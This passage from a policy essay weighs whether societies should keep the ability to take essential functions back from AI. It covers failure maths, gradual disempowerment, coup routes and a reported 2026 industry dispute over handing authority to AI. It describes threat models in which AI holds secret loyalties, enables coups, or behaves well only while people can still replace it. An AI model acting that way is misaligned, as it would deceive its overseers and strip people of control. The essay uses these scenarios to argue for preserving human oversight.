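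Suppose *p* is 10%, *t* 50%, *w* 60% and *q* 50%, which multiply to 1.5%. If the loss *L* is equivalent to 20 years of economic output, the fallback is worth 0.3 years of output, enough to pay for one that costs 1% of output a year for 30 years. If each of the four chances is half as large, the fallback is worth a sixteenth as much. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Even a vast *L*, such as human extinction, does not by itself show that the fallback is worth having, because people with the power to take back control could also do permanent harm, for instance by setting up a lasting dictatorship.

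### Ten functions and one emergency team

The chance that people can successfully take over from AI, *q*, could be much lower for a whole society than for any one of its functions. Suppose AI runs ten functions, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. Each fails 5% of the time, and all ten share one emergency team, which can cover only one function at a time.

If each of the ten functions is down 5% of the time, an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 functions are down at any moment. If failures are independent, at least one function is down 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time, and the team covers one function whenever that happens. That leaves an average of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 functions uncovered. If all ten rely on one AI model and fail together, the team covers one and leaves nine uncovered 5% of the time, so the average is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

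| Emergency teams | Functions uncovered on average, independent failures | Functions uncovered on average, all failing together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A second team removes most of the problem if failures are independent, but helps little if they are correlated. Each of the ten owners could also test the same team separately, find that it does the job, and honestly list it in an emergency plan, but the team would be only a nominal fallback if everything failed at once.

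Dividing the functions equally between two models that fail independently lowers the average only from 0.45 to 0.40, but cuts the chance of losing all ten at once from 5% to 0.25%. In practice, two companies' models may share data centres, chips or training data, so their failures would not be fully independent.

Functions also depend on each other. A hospital that can switch to paper records still needs electricity, water and staff who can get to work. If a society needs ten fallbacks, and each works independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

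People also could not run an economy at the scale AI had made possible. When British air traffic staff had to type in flight plans, they managed 7% to 9% of normal capacity. Airlines could cancel flights, but a country cannot go without most of its food. A society-wide fallback therefore has to start with what people need to survive and include a plan for rationing the rest.

### Losing influence without deciding to

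A society might give up the option to take control back from AI without ever voting on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears, and people's votes and spending decisions may not be enough to keep economies and states serving them.

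Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because its rivals' AI decides faster. Firms stop training people for jobs that AI seems likely to do soon, and students stop choosing those jobs, so the skills start to disappear before AI can do the work. People earn a smaller share of income and have less influence over what the economy produces. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Meanwhile, output may grow quickly and public services may improve, so there is no obvious moment to object.

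Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would not solve the problem. Citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them, which would give the state economic leverage. Companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing the rules.

The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how fast it would work. Its best historical evidence is that oil-rich states that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less responsive to them. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway is not a test of what happens when people do neither.

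*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious accident or a collapse in investment could interrupt the process while many people still knew how to do the work. That would give a society another chance to decide, although people might first have to take the work back from AI without having planned for it.

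If the mechanism is real, it makes a handover hard to undo, as the third premise requires. Skill loss can already make a handover hard to reverse, and this mechanism adds political obstacles. By the time people want to go back, those who would lose from the change may control the money and the law.

### Whether people would learn in time

Information about AI's long-run behaviour is useful only if it arrives while people can still act. Suppose 4% of those who have done a job by hand leave it each year and nobody replaces them. After 10 years 66% remain, after 20 years 44%, and after 30 years 29%. If a fault took 30 years to appear, few people would still be able to respond, and most of them would be close to retirement.

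Bostrom argued in 2013 that societies usually deal with risks by watching what goes wrong and preventing a repeat, which does not work if the first failure leaves no chance to learn from it. Gans's argument that wide use reveals hidden harms is a partial answer, provided society keeps the fallback in the meantime.

Some of the uncertainty may never go away, because an AI system, or a government that relies on one, may behave well while people can replace it and worse once they cannot. A trial in one city would not show whether this would happen, since the rest of the country could still step in. Only a full handover would show it, and by then people could no longer take control back, so the fallback serves only as insurance against this danger.

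### Competition between companies and between states

A company or country that pays for a fallback may lose ground to rivals that do not. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They expect the same pressure on states, especially in defence.

Their argument is strongest against requiring people to approve each decision, which slows everything down. A fallback can be much less of a burden, because AI can do the daily work at full speed while some people practise doing it themselves. The burden depends on whether the fallback takes a fixed share of output or reduces growth. A country that gives up 3% of its output every year stays 3% poorer than an otherwise equal rival, which most countries could bear. If its economy instead grows by 2% a year while the rival's grows by 3%, it will be 18% smaller than the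 rival's after 20 years and 39% smaller after 50.

Within one country, a law can remove the disadvantage of keeping a fallback by requiring every company to keep one. This is harder between countries. MacAskill discusses a similar problem, slowing down AI development, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). If either the United States or China goes slowly, the other could go fast. But he thinks neither country's leaders want change so rapid that it threatens their position, and that each would find out if the other sped up. They could then speed up too, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than if each country chose only once.

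Other countries would find it hard to tell a working fallback from one that exists only on paper. Countries could invite foreign observers to drills in which people take over from AI, as armies sometimes do with military exercises, but they would be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses to a rival.

### Who would hold the power to take over

Any group that can take a society's systems back from AI can also try to seize them for itself. A president could announce that the AI had become dangerous, then put loyal officials in charge of the courts or the electoral roll. Bostrom warned that people could exploit speculative talk of catastrophe to justify oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties.

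Leaving everything to AI does not remove this danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in an analysis cited by Forethought, describe three routes to an AI-enabled coup: AI systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful tools. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order to fire on a crowd or falsify a count. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an important check on governments, and automated security forces would weaken it.

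The risk of misuse therefore depends on which part of the fallback a few people control. A master switch is easy to abuse because one faction can hold it, while the ability to do the work is much harder to capture because it is spread among thousands of engineers, nurses and clerks who would all have to cooperate. A country could keep that ability widespread and require several branches of government to agree before anyone uses the switch. This requirement would slow the response to an emergency, so officials might be allowed to halt a system at once but need wider approval to run it themselves for more than a few days.

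In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes letting a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, decide how fast AI should advance. A similar assembly could decide when to end a takeover, since officials who have just gained power are badly placed to judge that. It would still need people willing to carry out its decision.

Even with honest leaders, people may fail to use the option. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this objection to a different option value argument, that humanity should survive now and decide later whether its future is worth having. It argues that people in the worst futures are the least likely to be able, or to want, to think carefully and act. The same could be true in an AI takeover. If AI controlled what people read, they might not know that anything was wrong.

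In the formula, *w* and *q* must therefore be the chances in a world where AI control has already gone wrong, and these may be far lower than today's. The objection weakens the case most when the disaster is total. It weakens it less when AI is visibly failing at some things but people still have reliable news and working institutions, and this kind of failure may also be more likely.

### If AI governs better than people

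Some people in the industry think society will stop wanting the option to take back control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes the reasoning of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. On this view, if AI proved clearly better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. Supporters compare giving up control to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show they are safer. Banerjee and colleagues' proof that a cost-minimising organisation never returns to people formalises the same idea.

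The comparison works for tasks with an agreed measure of success. Waymo's record was a good reason not to ask passengers to drive, because almost everyone wants fewer crashes. A tax system or a constitution has no agreed measure, because people disagree about what a good result would be. An AI might score well on one group's measure and fail on another's, so letting it decide would settle the disagreement in favour of whoever chose the measure.

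A fallback can also have value if it is never used. Workers who can strike have some influence even in years without strikes. If citizens no longer do the work, they can only threaten to stop using the AI, and that threat is credible only if they could manage without it. This would give them less influence than doing the work every day, but it would give governments and AI companies one reason to keep listening to them.

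### Lives lost to delay

Caution also has victims. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence makes everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now is better for their life expectancy than never launching it when

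(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

When people can also wait for safer AI, the best delay in his model is usually under ten years, and longer only if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not endorse this perspective as the correct one, all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 is one of the people the paper is about, writes in *full speed ahead* that the case for speed is abhorrent in present circumstances.

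Based on the daily death toll, a year's delay would cause at most about 62 million deaths, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. By that count, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. People who think a year of safety research would achieve this should want to wait, even if they care only about those now alive.

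Keeping a fallback need not cause any such delay. AI can design drugs while people stay able to run the hospitals and the power grid, so society mainly bears the holding cost. MacAskill's "long reflection", a safe and stable period for working out what a good society would be, need not delay medicine either. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his view that it could be worth spending many centuries on this before irreversible steps such as spreading across the stars. People could put off settling other stars without putting off a cure for cancer, which matters because a single century at today's death rate means about 6 billion deaths.

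### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that society would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

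Executives at other companies had already spoken against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Anthropic told Mills that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern society but thinks letting it complete some tasks alone, such as driving a car or designing a drug, would save many lives. He also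 said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including letting AI develop more powerful AI by itself. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism.

Axios stood by its report after the reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The companies compete with each other, so all of these executives have commercial reasons to present themselves as defenders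 of human control.

It is hard to tell how common the view is among AI developers. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls it a "silent consensus", but he told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the same resignation in someone building AI at a large company, who said he did not prefer a handover but could see no other outcome. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, though such an estimate is less reliable than a survey.

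Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound, but it does not address the worry about gradual disempowerment. A government can keep every formal power and still lose control as it automates one task after another, until ministers approve budgets they can't check. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. In the remarks that Mills and Castro report, neither Amodei nor his rivals proposed a way to keep people able to do the work.

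Governments have been similarly vague. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. A promise of human control, like the EU's oversight duties, can be kept by people who supervise a system but could not do its job themselves.

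### Comparing the proposals

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors. They expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. This is a reason to prefer measures that sacrifice little while the AI is working well.

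| Proposal | What it would preserve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve some functions for people | Skill and institutions, through daily work | Slower service, and officials may just follow the AI's advice |
| Put expiry dates on authority delegated to AI | The legal right to take a function back | Renewal is a formality if nobody else can do the work |
| Hold regular takeover drills | Some practice, and evidence of what works | Lost output, and staff know that the drill is coming |
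| Use several unrelated AI models | Service when one model fails | No human skill, and the models may share a flaw |

Reserving functions for humans is the most dependable way to keep people in practice, but also the most expensive, so a society should reserve only a few. The best candidates are the ones people would need to recover the others, such as restarting the power grid, commanding the armed forces, running courts and elections, and teaching the necessary skills. A judge who signs whatever the AI drafts gets little practice, so even in reserved functions, people would need to handle some cases entirely without AI.

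Expiry dates have a long history. Forethought quotes Thomas Jefferson's argument that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. It also describes Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The countries involved began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless legislators renew them, after perhaps 20 years or a set amount of computation. Twenty years seems far too long for AI that improves every few months.

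An expiry date on an AI's authority would not be enough to preserve the option of returning control to humans. If legislators could find nobody to do the work when the term ended, they would have to renew the AI's authority even if they didn't want to. To avoid this, they could make renewal conditional on a recent drill in which people did a stated share of the essential work without AI.

Such drills would have to cover several functions at once, because separate drills would not reveal the problem of the shared emergency team. Suppose each region works without AI for one day a year and loses half of that day's output. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, this would cost about $41 billion a year, or 0.14% of annual output. A month-long nationwide AI failure that halved output would cost $1.25 trillion. Drills that halved that loss would pay for themselves if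 such a failure happened at least once every 15 years. Limiting the drills to essential functions that make up a tenth of the economy would cut their cost to about $4 billion a year.

Going without AI one day a year is probably too little practice to keep anyone skilled, and no country has tried it, so the saving is a guess. A government could start by switching off a single model that many services in one city share, after warning residents well in advance and keeping the AI on standby for hospitals. It would find out within hours which emergency plans relied on the same people.
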